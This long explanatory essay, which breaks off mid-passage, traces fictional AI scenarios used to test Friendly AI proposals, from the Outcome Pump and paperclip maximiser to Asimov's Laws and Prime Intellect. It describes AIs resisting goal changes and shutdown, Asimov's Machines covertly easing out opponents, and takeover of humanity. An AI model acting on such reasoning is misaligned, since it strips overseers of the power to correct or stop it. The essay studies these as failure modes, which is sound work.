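# Fictional AI scenarios as illustrations of failure and tests of Friendly AI proposals

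## What is a fictional AI scenario, and who used them to think about safe AI?

A fictional AI scenario is a story that follows the consequences of an artificial intelligence acting on stated goals or rules. Novelists and film-makers had long told stories about thinking machines, such as Isaac Asimov's tales of robots that must obey Three Laws. From about 2000, a small circle of programmers and futurists, who argued mostly on internet mailing lists, expected machines to overtake human intelligence. They used such stories to explore whether a machine with apparently good goals could still produce a world that nobody wanted.

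One of their stock examples concerns the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Someone asks an AI to solve it, and the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem, killing humanity in the process. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) named this story the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe and recalled first hearing a version of it from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

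### The Singularity, seed AI and Friendly AI

These writers expected a Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than humans begin to drive technological change. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on a San Francisco conference where Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted believers into schools that disagreed about what it would be like. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had found it difficult to write about a future containing greater-than-human intelligence, and compared that future to a black hole, whose horizon no outside observer can see past. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from accelerating progress in information technology and expected people to augment themselves until they became the superintelligent machines. The mathematician I. J. Good had reasoned that intelligence produces technology, so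 an intelligence that uses technology to improve itself enters a feedback loop and becomes superintelligent.

Yudkowsky built on Good's loop. He expected the first superintelligence to grow out of a seed AI, meaning an AI of modest ability that could improve its own design until it became vastly more capable. This might take weeks or hours, and Yudkowsky wrote that the machine would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". The outcome would depend on how it used that power. Friendly AI was his term for an advanced AI designed so that its effects on humanity are reliably good. The capital F marks a technical sense of the word, which covers outward behaviour that people would roughly describe as friendly and does not imply that the machine has anything like human feelings of friendship. A "failure of Friendliness" is a mistake that leads an otherwise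 Friendly AI to do something unFriendly. It becomes catastrophic if the AI no longer aims to be Friendly at all, because it then has no reason to correct the mistake.

### From SL4 to LessWrong

Much of the early argument took place on SL4, a mailing list whose first message was sent on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for Shock Level Four, from a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* gives a rule of thumb that readers are probably at the level where the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones seem flaky. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002) described it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* as a "topic focus" list, meant more for advanced subjects than for going over the basics again.

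On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to Timelines, the institute gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its founders meant to build such an AI themselves, so for them a story about how a design could go wrong was close to a design review.

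The disagreements were often about which scenario to plan for. In an October 2000 message titled *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had been trading comments on SL4 with Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Webmind. Goertzel seemed to picture a Friendly AI that grew smarter slowly and kept operating within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

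The discussion later moved away from SL4. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how people there reasoned, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), and mostly stopped posting to work on AI safety directly. When that work went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought it required. The economist Robin Hanson started the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other principal contributor, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts from it to start a new site, LessWrong. SIAI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

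According to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, safety work from 2000 to 2012 had close ties to transhumanism, the movement in favour of using technology to go beyond human biological limits. This probably explains some of the scenarios' matter-of-fact tone, since people who already assumed that someone would one day rearrange matter atom by atom could discuss a machine that dismantles the solar system as an engineering problem.

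### Why they wrote stories

No self-improving superintelligence existed in 2001, so nobody could run an experiment on one. Yudkowsky's nearest example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It was made up of rules of thumb that could modify other rules of thumb, including the ones that did the modifying. Many of the new rules crashed, and Eurisko discarded them. Eurisko had no general intelligence. Yudkowsky had never managed to find its source code and worked from Lenat's original papers.

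Waiting to test a real system also looked unsafe. Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that the first version must reach superhuman ability with no unrecoverable errors, since nobody could count on shutting it down. If he was right, people could run the decisive experiment only once.

People also talked past each other. He observed that if you ask twenty futurists what a Friendly AI does, you get twenty answers, because each has a different machine in mind. One imagines a program of roughly human ability running a city's traffic lights, while another imagines a superintelligence acting as the "operating system" for all the matter around the sun. A fictional scenario specifies the machine, its powers and its instructions, so people who disagree about the ending are at least disagreeing about the same thing.

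This situation lasted for about two decades. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers had debated for years, "usually as pure philosophy", whether an AI could use examples to learn the boundaries of what people want. By then AI systems had become capable enough for the research group Redwood Research to try it, using 4,300 pieces of fan fiction.

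A writer still could not narrate the plans of a mind far cleverer than the writer's own, as Vinge had pointed out. Yudkowsky conceded that some of what lay beyond the Singularity might be as unforeseeable to people as the NASDAQ is to a dog. But a writer could examine the machine's goal. One can work out from the machine's instructions whether turning the solar system into computers would count as success, without knowing how the machine would do it.

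### Illustrations, counterexamples and forecasts

Writers used fictional AI scenarios for different purposes, and much confusion comes from judging a scenario written for one purpose by the standards of another.

Some scenarios are meant only to illustrate a failure mode, a distinct way in which a design can produce a result its makers would reject. The Riemann story does this for readers who have never thought about the matter. The story need not be likely, and nobody need ever have proposed building such a machine, but it must get the mechanism right so that readers understand how a harmless-sounding goal leads to the harm.

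The same story becomes a counterexample when someone uses it against a particular proposal. Yudkowsky imagined a sceptic using the Riemann case this way against a one-paragraph definition of Friendliness. The events still only need to be possible, but the AI must comply fully with the definition, because we can't learn whether a rule is good enough from a machine that breaks it.

A forecast has to meet a harder standard than a counterexample, because it claims that something will happen, or at least how probable it is. Being very unlikely is a serious objection to a forecast but may not be an objection to a counterexample at all. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was careful on this point. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano (2021) told a story in which making AI safe is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and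 the outcome is worse than he expected. He guessed that the story sat at the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those scales, and he presented it as the latest of many "gradually-improving stories".

Scenarios used to think about safe AI have different purposes from entertainment. Yudkowsky pointed out that drama needs a conflict of wills, so popular stories about AI tend to be about enslavement, revolt and betrayal, regardless of what real machines would be like. He gave the example of *Terminator 2*. In the cinema version, a killer robot picks up human behaviour just by spending time with people. About twenty minutes of cut footage supply a cause, in which a boy flips a hardware switch that lets the robot's chip learn, then tells it to acquire human behaviours. Yudkowsky thought the cinema version was the better film and the uncut one the better explanation. A scenario meant as an illustration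 needs that kind of causal detail. A counterexample to a safety proposal cannot rely on a villain who simply ignores the rules, and a forecast should not include a last-second rescue for dramatic effect.

Philosophers' thought experiments are closer to AI scenarios, but a bare thought experiment describes a situation for the reader to judge, and little has to happen in it. *Creating Friendly AI* contains one about an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer, so a Friendly traffic controller should use whichever side is in fact safer. The example separates a disagreement about facts from one about values without describing what the controller does next. A scenario is mainly about what the AI does next. An illustration shows how a goal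 leads to harm, a counterexample shows that an agent following the proposal could cause harm in that way, and a forecast adds a claim about how likely this is.

### The counterexample test

Most safety proposals rest on the claim that any agent that satisfies some condition P will have acceptable effects. One possible agent that satisfies P but has unacceptable effects is enough to refute this claim, though not the weaker claim that agents satisfying P will usually behave well. Testing a proposal this way takes four steps.

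1. State the proposal exactly.
2. Imagine a very capable agent that satisfies it.
3. Find an outcome that people would reject.
4. Patch the proposal, abandon it, or show that the story could not happen.

A tired parent might give a household robot the rule "When the child cries, do whatever stops the crying soonest." A robot that can only rock the cot and play a lullaby will follow this rule without causing trouble. But if the robot can also open cupboards, read labels and predict how a child's body responds to drugs, it may find that a sedative works fastest. Giving the child one would obey the rule perfectly but horrify the parent.

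The parent can patch the rule by adding "without drugs or physical force". But a capable robot might then find that a sudden frightening noise works nearly as fast, or that handing over sweets at the first whimper does. Even if the parent rules those out too, there is a deeper problem. Crying carries information, and a robot that trained the child never to cry would leave the parent unaware of an ear infection. The parent might then replace the rule with a different request, such as finding out what is wrong and fetching an adult. Or the manufacturer might answer that the robot on sale has no arms, only a speaker and a lamp. Such a robot couldn't give the child a sedative, but it could still make a frightening noise.

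The second step is needed because the flaw appeared only when the robot became more capable. Yudkowsky explained the policy with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of drivers will turn up, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He thought someone planning for Friendly AI should think like the engineer, because a design that stays safe with enormous power will probably be safe running traffic lights, but a design that is safe in that job may not be safe with more power. By his rough arithmetic, a few million lives depend on a traffic system and billions on a superintelligence, so on a strict count of lives, a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence should weigh as much in planning as the certainty of the traffic system. He did not accept such strict counting, but he thought the stakes should affect which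 cases people prepare for. He also recognized that assumptions can become so pessimistic that no design would pass, and then the test is no longer useful for telling good proposals from bad ones.

The third step relies on the audience. Yudkowsky noted that asking "what if the AI interprets X to mean Y?" has force only because everyone listening already agrees that Y is horrible. People easily agree that human extinction is. Agreement also came easily at the 2007 conference, where, Bailey reported, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the values that ancient Greeks would have given their AIs. Those AIs would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights, which is a problem for any proposal that builders simply install the values of their own day. The procedure settles much less when people disagree about whether an outcome is bad.

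Some scenarios came from published fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, people live as software in a community whose deepest programming makes it impossible to intervene in a citizen's mind without consent. Egan himself notes that a citizen who goes mad may suffer for tens of thousands of years of subjective time, too damaged to authorise help. Yudkowsky reprinted the passage with queries in square brackets. He put "defined how?" after "without consent", objecting that nobody had stated the rule exactly. He also asked whether the mad citizen had failed to authorise help in advance, which suggests fixing the problem by letting citizens consent ahead of time.

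Yudkowsky eventually applied the method to his own AI designs. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described looking back in late 2002 at the designs he had proposed in 1997 and asking what they "really would have done", so far as they were coherent enough for the question to have an answer. He concluded that they would have killed him and everyone else. Rather than try to patch them, he decided that he was not ready to write code and stopped.

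## Why does a wish granted to the letter go wrong?

The robot that sedates a crying child obeys its instruction exactly. Wishes in folk tales go wrong in the same way, and Norbert Wiener used several of these tales to warn about automation. Wiener was the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. By 1960 he thought the public badly underestimated machines' ability to do things their makers did not understand.

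### Wiener and literal-minded magic

Wiener (1960) retold two stories in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy uses his absent master's magic to make a broom carry water. The broom will not stop, and the boy is close to drowning when the master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man receives a talisman that grants three wishes, and he wishes for £200. Soon an official arrives from the factory where his son works. The son has died in the machinery, and the company, admitting no responsibility, is sending £200 as consolation. The second wish brings the son back as a ghost, and the third sends the ghost away.

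The wishes fail for different reasons. The father left out a condition, that the money should not cost him his son. The apprentice asked for something he did want until the tub was full, but he had no way to stop it. In 1960 Wiener worried mostly about the apprentice's problem. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them, and machines worked so fast that their owners might understand a mistake only after the damage was done. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. An off switch would not necessarily save him, because he might not know when to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense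 his body's position.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener paid more attention to the father's problem. Magic in these tales, he wrote, follows the wording of a request, even when the person meant something different or would have been wiser to wish for something else. He expected the same of machines that learn. A machine set to win a game will ignore everything except victory under the rules. In a war game, it may win by exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival. Wiener saw this as a practical concern, because he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with using learning machines to decide when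 to launch atomic weapons. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used such weapons, so whoever wrote the rules of the game would be guessing what to include.

Wiener thought feedback keeps ordinary requests from ending this way. People usually compare the results so far with what they hoped for and turn back if they dislike what they see, so they never need to state the whole wish in advance. A machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished removes this protection. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also had little faith in failsafe devices, because they help only against dangers the designer has already recognised. He thought vague statements of purpose had done little harm in the past mainly because people lacked the technical means to carry them very far.

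### The Outcome Pump

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a wish-granting device with no mind, so its failures can't be blamed on malice. The monkey's paw leaves that explanation open, because a holy man enchanted it to prove the folly of defying fate, and it seems to grant wishes in the cruellest way available.

The Outcome Pump is a device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you connect it to a coin, specify heads, and toss the coin, you will see heads, because time resets whenever the coin lands tails. The pump cannot break the laws of physics. If the requested outcome is too improbable, the time machine breaks down first.

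The user can also score outcomes, rather than just pass or fail them, by giving each a different chance of a reset. If time resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, the odds move from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. To get the most money from a mysterious cash-dispensing machine, the user would make a reset slightly less likely for each larger sum. Yudkowsky called this scoring rule the "future function".

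Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. You use a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, but you have an Outcome Pump in your pocket. It can't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. You hold up a photograph of her, have the device pick out her whole body, and tell it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. You press Enter and look around for a fire engine. The gas main explodes, the building blows apart, and your mother's broken body flies through the air, rapidly getting further from where the centre used to be.

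A wish can go wrong without any malice on the device's part. If a course of events had probability p before you switched the device on, and the device resets time with probability r when those events happen, then the chance that history settles on that course is proportional to p × (1 − r). With a plain pass-or-fail request, r is 0 for every history that satisfies the request and 1 for every other. Statisticians call this conditioning on an outcome. The histories that fail are ruled out, and the rest keep the same relative probabilities as before.

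As an invented example, suppose firefighters would have rescued your mother with probability 0.001, an explosion would have thrown her clear with probability 0.009, and she would otherwise have stayed inside. You ask only that she get out. The device eliminates the outcomes in which she stays, which had a probability of 0.99, and leaves a total of 0.010. The explosion accounts for 0.009 of that, so there is a 90% chance that the explosion is how she gets out. It was already nine times as likely as the rescue, and your request didn't distinguish between them.

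Scoring by distance makes the explosion even more likely. Suppose a rescue would leave her 30 metres from the centre and the explosion 90 metres, and the chance of keeping a history rises in proportion to distance. The weights become 0.001 × 30 = 0.03 for the rescue and 0.009 × 90 = 0.81 for the explosion, which raises the explosion's share to about 96%. Even if the two had started out equally likely, the explosion would end up three times as likely. A stronger device could score higher still, and Yudkowsky suggested a nuclear weapon, or flinging her body out of the solar system.

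The Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a huge penalty to any history in which you press it, so the device should steer away from results that upset you. But as you start to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you. The penalty applied to pressing the button, which usually accompanies regret, rather than to regret itself. The button could stay unpressed because you were satisfied or because you couldn't reach it, and your mother's death left only the second possibility.

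### Why another clause doesn't help

Forbidding explosions is the obvious repair, but it doesn't make the wish safe. When Yudkowsky adds a penalty for outcomes that scatter the building materials over too large a volume, your mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Suppose the first list of exits left out such a fall, which has an invented probability of 0.004. Once you rule out the explosion, only the rescue and the fall remain, and the fall has an 80% chance. Forbidding one bad exit makes the rescue and every bad exit you haven't thought of more likely, all in the same proportion.

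People overlook these ways out because they discard plans with terrible consequences before they notice having considered them. If somebody asked you to get his mother out of a fire, blowing up the building would never occur to you, so the request sounds safer than it is. Yudkowsky drew a parallel with some early biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who argued that selection in favour of small populations would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only solutions they would have used themselves.

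The Open-Source Wish Project took the opposite view and tried to word wishes so thoroughly that no genie could spoil them. Yudkowsky opened his post with the project's Wish For Immortality 1.1, which asks for a body that heals "three sigmas faster than the average", meaning three standard deviations. It also asks for protection from illness or injury that causes pain or disability for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year, which still permits nine days of agony every year. Yudkowsky drafted a similar wish for the burning building. It defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half the wisher's genes, then rules out exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has an outside, and having a rescue worker carry out her body after the fire is over. He thought the project futile, except as an illustration of how not to think about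 the problem.

Yudkowsky argued in part that a list of prohibitions cannot rank the outcomes it allows. You would rather your mother came out unhurt than badly burned. You would rather a firefighter led her out than a giant purple monster seized her, though you would take the monster over letting her burn. Would you accept the death of the family dog, if a car hit it as it ran for help? Would you accept the death of a convicted murderer who tried to save her, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue? Would your answers change if she had only eighteen months to live anyway? You can answer most of these questions when asked, but you did not have the answers written down beforehand. A wish that anticipated them all would be an enormous table of your judgements of every possible course of events. He compared this to programming a chess computer by entering a move for every possible position.

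The judgements a person would make have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of their shortest complete description, but that description can still be long. He denied that the judgements reduce to happiness or reproductive success, and wrote, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Some genies, in his account, are too weak or too stupid to do much. Others share all your criteria of judgement, so you can just let them act without wording a wish. He held that no wish is safe with any other genie.

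That last claim is too strong for the Outcome Pump as he described it. You could reverse the regret button, so that time resets unless you inspect the result and then type a long password to approve it. A history in which your mother dies and you approve anyway would require someone to deceive you, coerce you or change your mind, which is much less likely than a fire engine arriving. For a rescue that takes ten minutes, this would probably work. But the password relies on your whole judgement instead of a description of it, which fits Yudkowsky's point about where the criteria have to come from. It also protects you much less if you cannot judge the results by looking, as with a wish about the next century, or if the device is so powerful that fooling you is an easy way to get your approval.

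In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the post, complaining that people were citing it as proof that he and MIRI used to think a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He called that reading false and pointed out that the example does not contain an AI. He said the post was about how complex human values are, which matters for AI because it affects how much one has to get a superintelligence to *want*. He is right on the main point, because the device in the example understands nothing and so is not evidence of what a clever machine would understand. The objection that such a machine would grasp what the wisher meant needs a separate answer. But readers had reason to see a parable about AI, since Yudkowsky sorts genies by power and intelligence in the post and warns that a more intelligent one would find routes no human would think of.

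### The paperclip maximiser

The most famous scenario in the field, which involves paperclips, has no wisher, or at least none that its first readers could see clearly. Nick Bostrom (2003), a philosopher at Oxford, mentioned paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he discussed superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field.

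The paperclips first appear in a list of reasons not to expect such a machine to resemble a person. Bostrom wrote that its only goal could be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He returned to the example when discussing the risks, where a well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine would turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

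This resembles Wiener's bottle factory, which also makes too much of a harmless product. But the factory stops when its owner notices the full warehouse, or at the latest when he runs out of money. Bostrom's machine can foresee that its makers will try to stop it and plans accordingly. The Outcome Pump makes no plans and carries out one request at a time.

Yudkowsky later defined the goal exactly in *Paperclip maximizer*. The machine's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Given two actions, it always takes the one it expects to produce more utility. No number of paperclips is enough, and everything else matters only as a means to that goal. If sparing humanity would yield a trillion paperclips and not sparing it would yield a trillion and one, each lasting equally long,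 the machine would choose the second, even if it had no dislike of anyone.

Bostrom expected the machine to defend its goal because an agent whose goal is X judges every option by how much X will result, including the option of changing its goal to Y. An agent with goal Y would bring about less X, so the first agent will reject the change. The same reasoning gave Bostrom some comfort, because a machine that began with a friendly goal would protect that too, and he concluded that the choice of the first goal matters enormously. He limited the argument to agents with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. He said that it need not apply to human beings, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal at all. People might be able to persuade a machine with similarly conflicting motives to give up making paperclips.

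*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) turns the assumptions behind the story into two general claims. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine could still be fixated on paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Matter and energy are useful for making paperclips, curing diseases and proving theorems, so the machine would have a use for the planet even if its goal were less odd. A worthy goal could end just as badly. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* gives the example of an AI told to eliminate cancer, which could fully achieve its goal by vaporising everybody who might get it.

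### A bad choice of goal, or a failure to instil a good one?

The title of that LessWrong entry comes from a disagreement about what the paperclip story was meant to illustrate. Most people took it to be about a machine whose owners told it to make paperclips and got what they asked for. Writers on AI safety call this an outer alignment failure, in which the builders choose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the builders aim at a sensible goal but the process that forms the AI's motives produces a different one that looks random to humans. Such an AI might end up valuing tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips, hence the name "squiggles". The shapes would be tiny because, if each one counts equally, the smallest object that qualifies gives the most value for a given amount of matter.

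Yudkowsky had explained this meaning on Twitter by December 2018. In October 2022 he complained there that people had misunderstood the example, and called the usual lesson "false and not valuable". This puzzled the LessWrong user No77e (2023), who wrote in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* that popular introductions to AI risk used the example in just that way. One reader replied that the example is not very useful if the danger is only that people choose a dumb goal and the machine carries it out, but that it could also teach how precise a goal must be if a machine will do exactly what it is told. The Outcome Pump teaches the same lesson. Another reader thought the familiar version did harm, because nobody is going to build a paperclip maximiser, and people who rightly dismiss the story may dismiss the whole danger too. Those people are treating an illustration as a forecast,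 but a writer who wants to persuade them might still choose a better example.

Yudkowsky's account of the history is hard to confirm. He mentioned an AI devoted to making paperclips on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper, but only in passing, and he didn't say what its builders had intended. Bostrom's phrase "big mistake in designing its goal system" fits the outer reading better, though it could also cover programmers who never meant to mention paperclips. The two men may have had different lessons in mind from the start. An older version of the entry, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, named Bostrom as the first to describe the idea, but the current version names Yudkowsky.

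The two readings call for different remedies. If the builders chose the wrong goal, they can try to choose a better one, and the burning building example gives some idea of how much it would have to include. If training failed to instil the goal they chose, improving the goal is not enough, because they could train a machine on a complete description of human morality and still get one that pursues squiggles.

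## What did stories about robots bound by the Three Laws show?

A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because nothing outranks its one goal. An obvious remedy is to give every machine a few rules that take priority over its job, with human safety first. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots such rules in the 1940s, and they became so famous that SIAI ran a public campaign in 2004 to persuade people not to rely on them.

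### Asimov's Laws

The Three Laws of Robotics first appeared together in the short story "Runaround" (1942), which Asimov later collected in *I, Robot*. In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

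A robot should therefore sacrifice itself to carry out an order, and disobey an order to save a life. In "Runaround" this ranking fails. Two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, without mentioning that their lives depend on it. Gases near the pool could destroy the robot. Speedy was expensive, so its makers gave it an unusually strong Third Law, and the casual wording of the order makes the Second Law unusually weak. The robot approaches the pool until the two laws balance, then circles it for hours, babbling.

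As written, the Laws always put obedience above self-preservation, but in Speedy's brain the two have strengths that can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger pushes the robot back with a force of 10 at the pool's edge, falling steadily to 0 at a distance of 100 metres. An urgent order with a force of 12 would take the robot all the way to the pool. A casual order with a force of 4 would take it only to 60 metres from the pool, where the push is also 4. One of the engineers finally walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy runs to save him because the First Law is much stronger than the other two.

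Asimov also wrote about what happens when people patch the Laws. In "Little Lost Robot", people work near weak radiation that does them no harm in short doses but ruins robots. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them and destroying themselves, so the owners order a few robots whose First Law forbids injuring people but not letting them come to harm through inaction. Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist, sees that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then decide not to. Letting go would not count as injuring anyone, because the robot could still prevent the injury, and failing to catch the weight would only be inaction.

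The failure in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is less visible. Four great computers, the Machines, manage the world's economy under the First Law, and war and unemployment have almost disappeared. Then small errors appear, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steel company producing too much. The head of the world government suspects that opponents of the Machines are disobeying them in order to discredit them. Calvin works out that the Machines have allowed for the disobedience and are using the errors to ease these opponents out of influential jobs. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They believe that losing them would harm humanity, so they protect themselves by slightly harming the few people who threaten them. They don't explain this, because the knowledge would hurt people's pride.

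Speedy has plainly gone wrong, and two competent engineers can fix it. The Machines' takeover, by contrast, doesn't show in the economic results, and nobody can reverse it. Calvin thinks this may be wonderful, since humanity has always been at the mercy of forces it did not understand and the Machines are at least benevolent. The head of the government is horrified. Asimov doesn't settle the disagreement, so the story is a counterexample only for readers who object to being ruled by benevolent machines they did not choose and cannot remove.

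Asimov later made the Machines' reasoning into a separate rule. The Zeroth Law, which he named in the novel *Robots and Empire*, applies the First Law to humanity and ranks it above the other three. The first robot to act on it, Giskard, cannot be sure that his choice will benefit humanity in the long run, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. In a later novel, another robot, Daneel, admits that the new law was the answer in theory, but "In practice, we could never decide." A robot can estimate an injury to one person, but Daneel calls humanity an abstraction.

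### When protection becomes confinement

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) make no such sacrifices of the few for the many. They are sleek black humanoids, built to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, who arrive in a small town and offer their services free. They take over the driving because people crash, and the cooking and carpentry because people cut themselves. Their elderly inventor tries to destroy the machine that controls them all and fails. The humanoids then operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no wish to fight them. The main character learns from this to tell them that he is perfectly happy, and he sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

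In July 2004 a reader of the technology site Slashdot brought up Williamson in reply to Carr's film review, *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*. The reader pointed out that if a robot can't let you come to harm, it will take away your circular saw, stop you driving and treat you like a five-year-old.

The duty to prevent harm has no natural limit, because almost everything people enjoy carries some risk. A robot that can run a whole town can remove even small risks. It has no reason to leave any risk alone unless its rules give some weight to what people lose when it intervenes.

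### *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*

Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* puts the Three Laws into a machine with almost unlimited power. Williams, a programmer, wrote it in 1994 and published it online in 2002.

A computer scientist called Lawrence builds a series of thinking computers. The Laws are so basic to their design that removing them would mean redoing ten years of work. At first the Laws work well. After a gunman opens fire in a television studio, the newest machine, Prime Intellect, refuses to let Lawrence go back on stage, even when he threatens to order it. Lawrence is annoyed but proud that the First Law has overruled the Second, as he intended.

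Prime Intellect's chips exchange signals through a fictional physical effect. The company that owns the chips threatens to close the project within two months. When the machine realises that Lawrence's job and its own existence are at stake, it gives higher priority to studying the physics of its chips. The Third Law would require it to protect itself. In less than a minute, it finds the mistake in accepted physics and learns how to move matter at will.

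The AI looks around the neighbourhood and finds a hospital, where Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours, is dying of a morphine overdose. Under the First Law it can't let her die, so it restarts her heart, removes the morphine molecule by molecule, and then removes the cancer. She is still frail, and it needs more computing power to understand why, so it copies its circuits into a block of silicon nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. Then it reads a medical encyclopaedia and learns that Caroline is frail because she is old, and that the same thing will happen to everybody unless something stops it. The First Law therefore requires it to abolish ageing.

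Lawrence, meanwhile, tries to limit what the machine may do. He uses the Debugger, a program for editing its concepts, to add rules against altering people without their permission and against reading their minds to predict their behaviour. The machine accepts both. It rejects a third rule, which would forbid it to use any technology on a person's surroundings without permission, because of an existing First Law conflict. From this, Lawrence realises that the machine must already be at work in the hospital. He could go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers, but he can't bring himself to do it, and he never gets another chance.

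Prime Intellect defends its goal just as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would, although its goal is kind. It has to refuse Lawrence's third rule because it must prevent harm, and it reckons that the rule would let a woman die. An earlier machine in the series had assured a reporter that it would switch itself off if its owner ordered it to. But by the time anyone wants Prime Intellect switched off, Caroline's life depends on it, so the First Law would presumably override the order.

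Prime Intellect soon replaces all the world's radioactive material with harmless atoms, which disables every nuclear weapon. According to TV Tropes, a website that catalogues the conventions of fiction, Prime Intellect then moves everyone into a simulation because it could not prevent a few suicides and can keep people safe more efficiently there. After this move, which the characters call the Change, nobody dies permanently and people can have nearly anything they ask for.

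Prime Intellect shut down all of the roughly 400 other worlds that had life on them. In a conversation set almost six hundred years later, Lawrence insists that the aliens are only inactive. Caroline replies that if nobody is going to revive them, they are dead. Prime Intellect reasoned that the aliens might one day do to humanity what it had just done to them. Lawrence describes this as "a very small risk of a very great harm", and he had defined "human" in a way that excluded aliens and animals. Suppose, as an invented example, that the aliens had a one-in-a-million chance of eventually killing five billion people. The expected loss would be 5,000 human lives. Because the First Law gives alien lives no weight, even this small risk would justify shutting down any number of alien worlds under that law.

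The Second Law causes trouble inside the simulation. People known as Death Jockeys order violent deaths for themselves, under contracts that forbid the machine to step in until the moment of death, when it restores them. Lawrence's rule about minds forbids the machine to work out what a neuron does, but it must still stimulate any particular neuron a person tells it to. Some people find their own pleasure centres this way by trial and error, have the machine stimulate them continuously, and never do anything else.

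Prime Intellect used to recognise people by their bodies, but many have since turned into animals or given up bodies, and it is not sure whether they are still human. Lawrence thinks it now defines a human as anything that began in a human body and keeps giving it things to do. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the Laws tell Prime Intellect to do things for human beings, and it identifies human beings by the fact that it does things for them.

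Lawrence can still watch the machine's calculations, though it no longer lets him change anything. For any possible action, and for each law, it computes a ratio:

*action potential = harm expected from acting ÷ harm expected from not acting*

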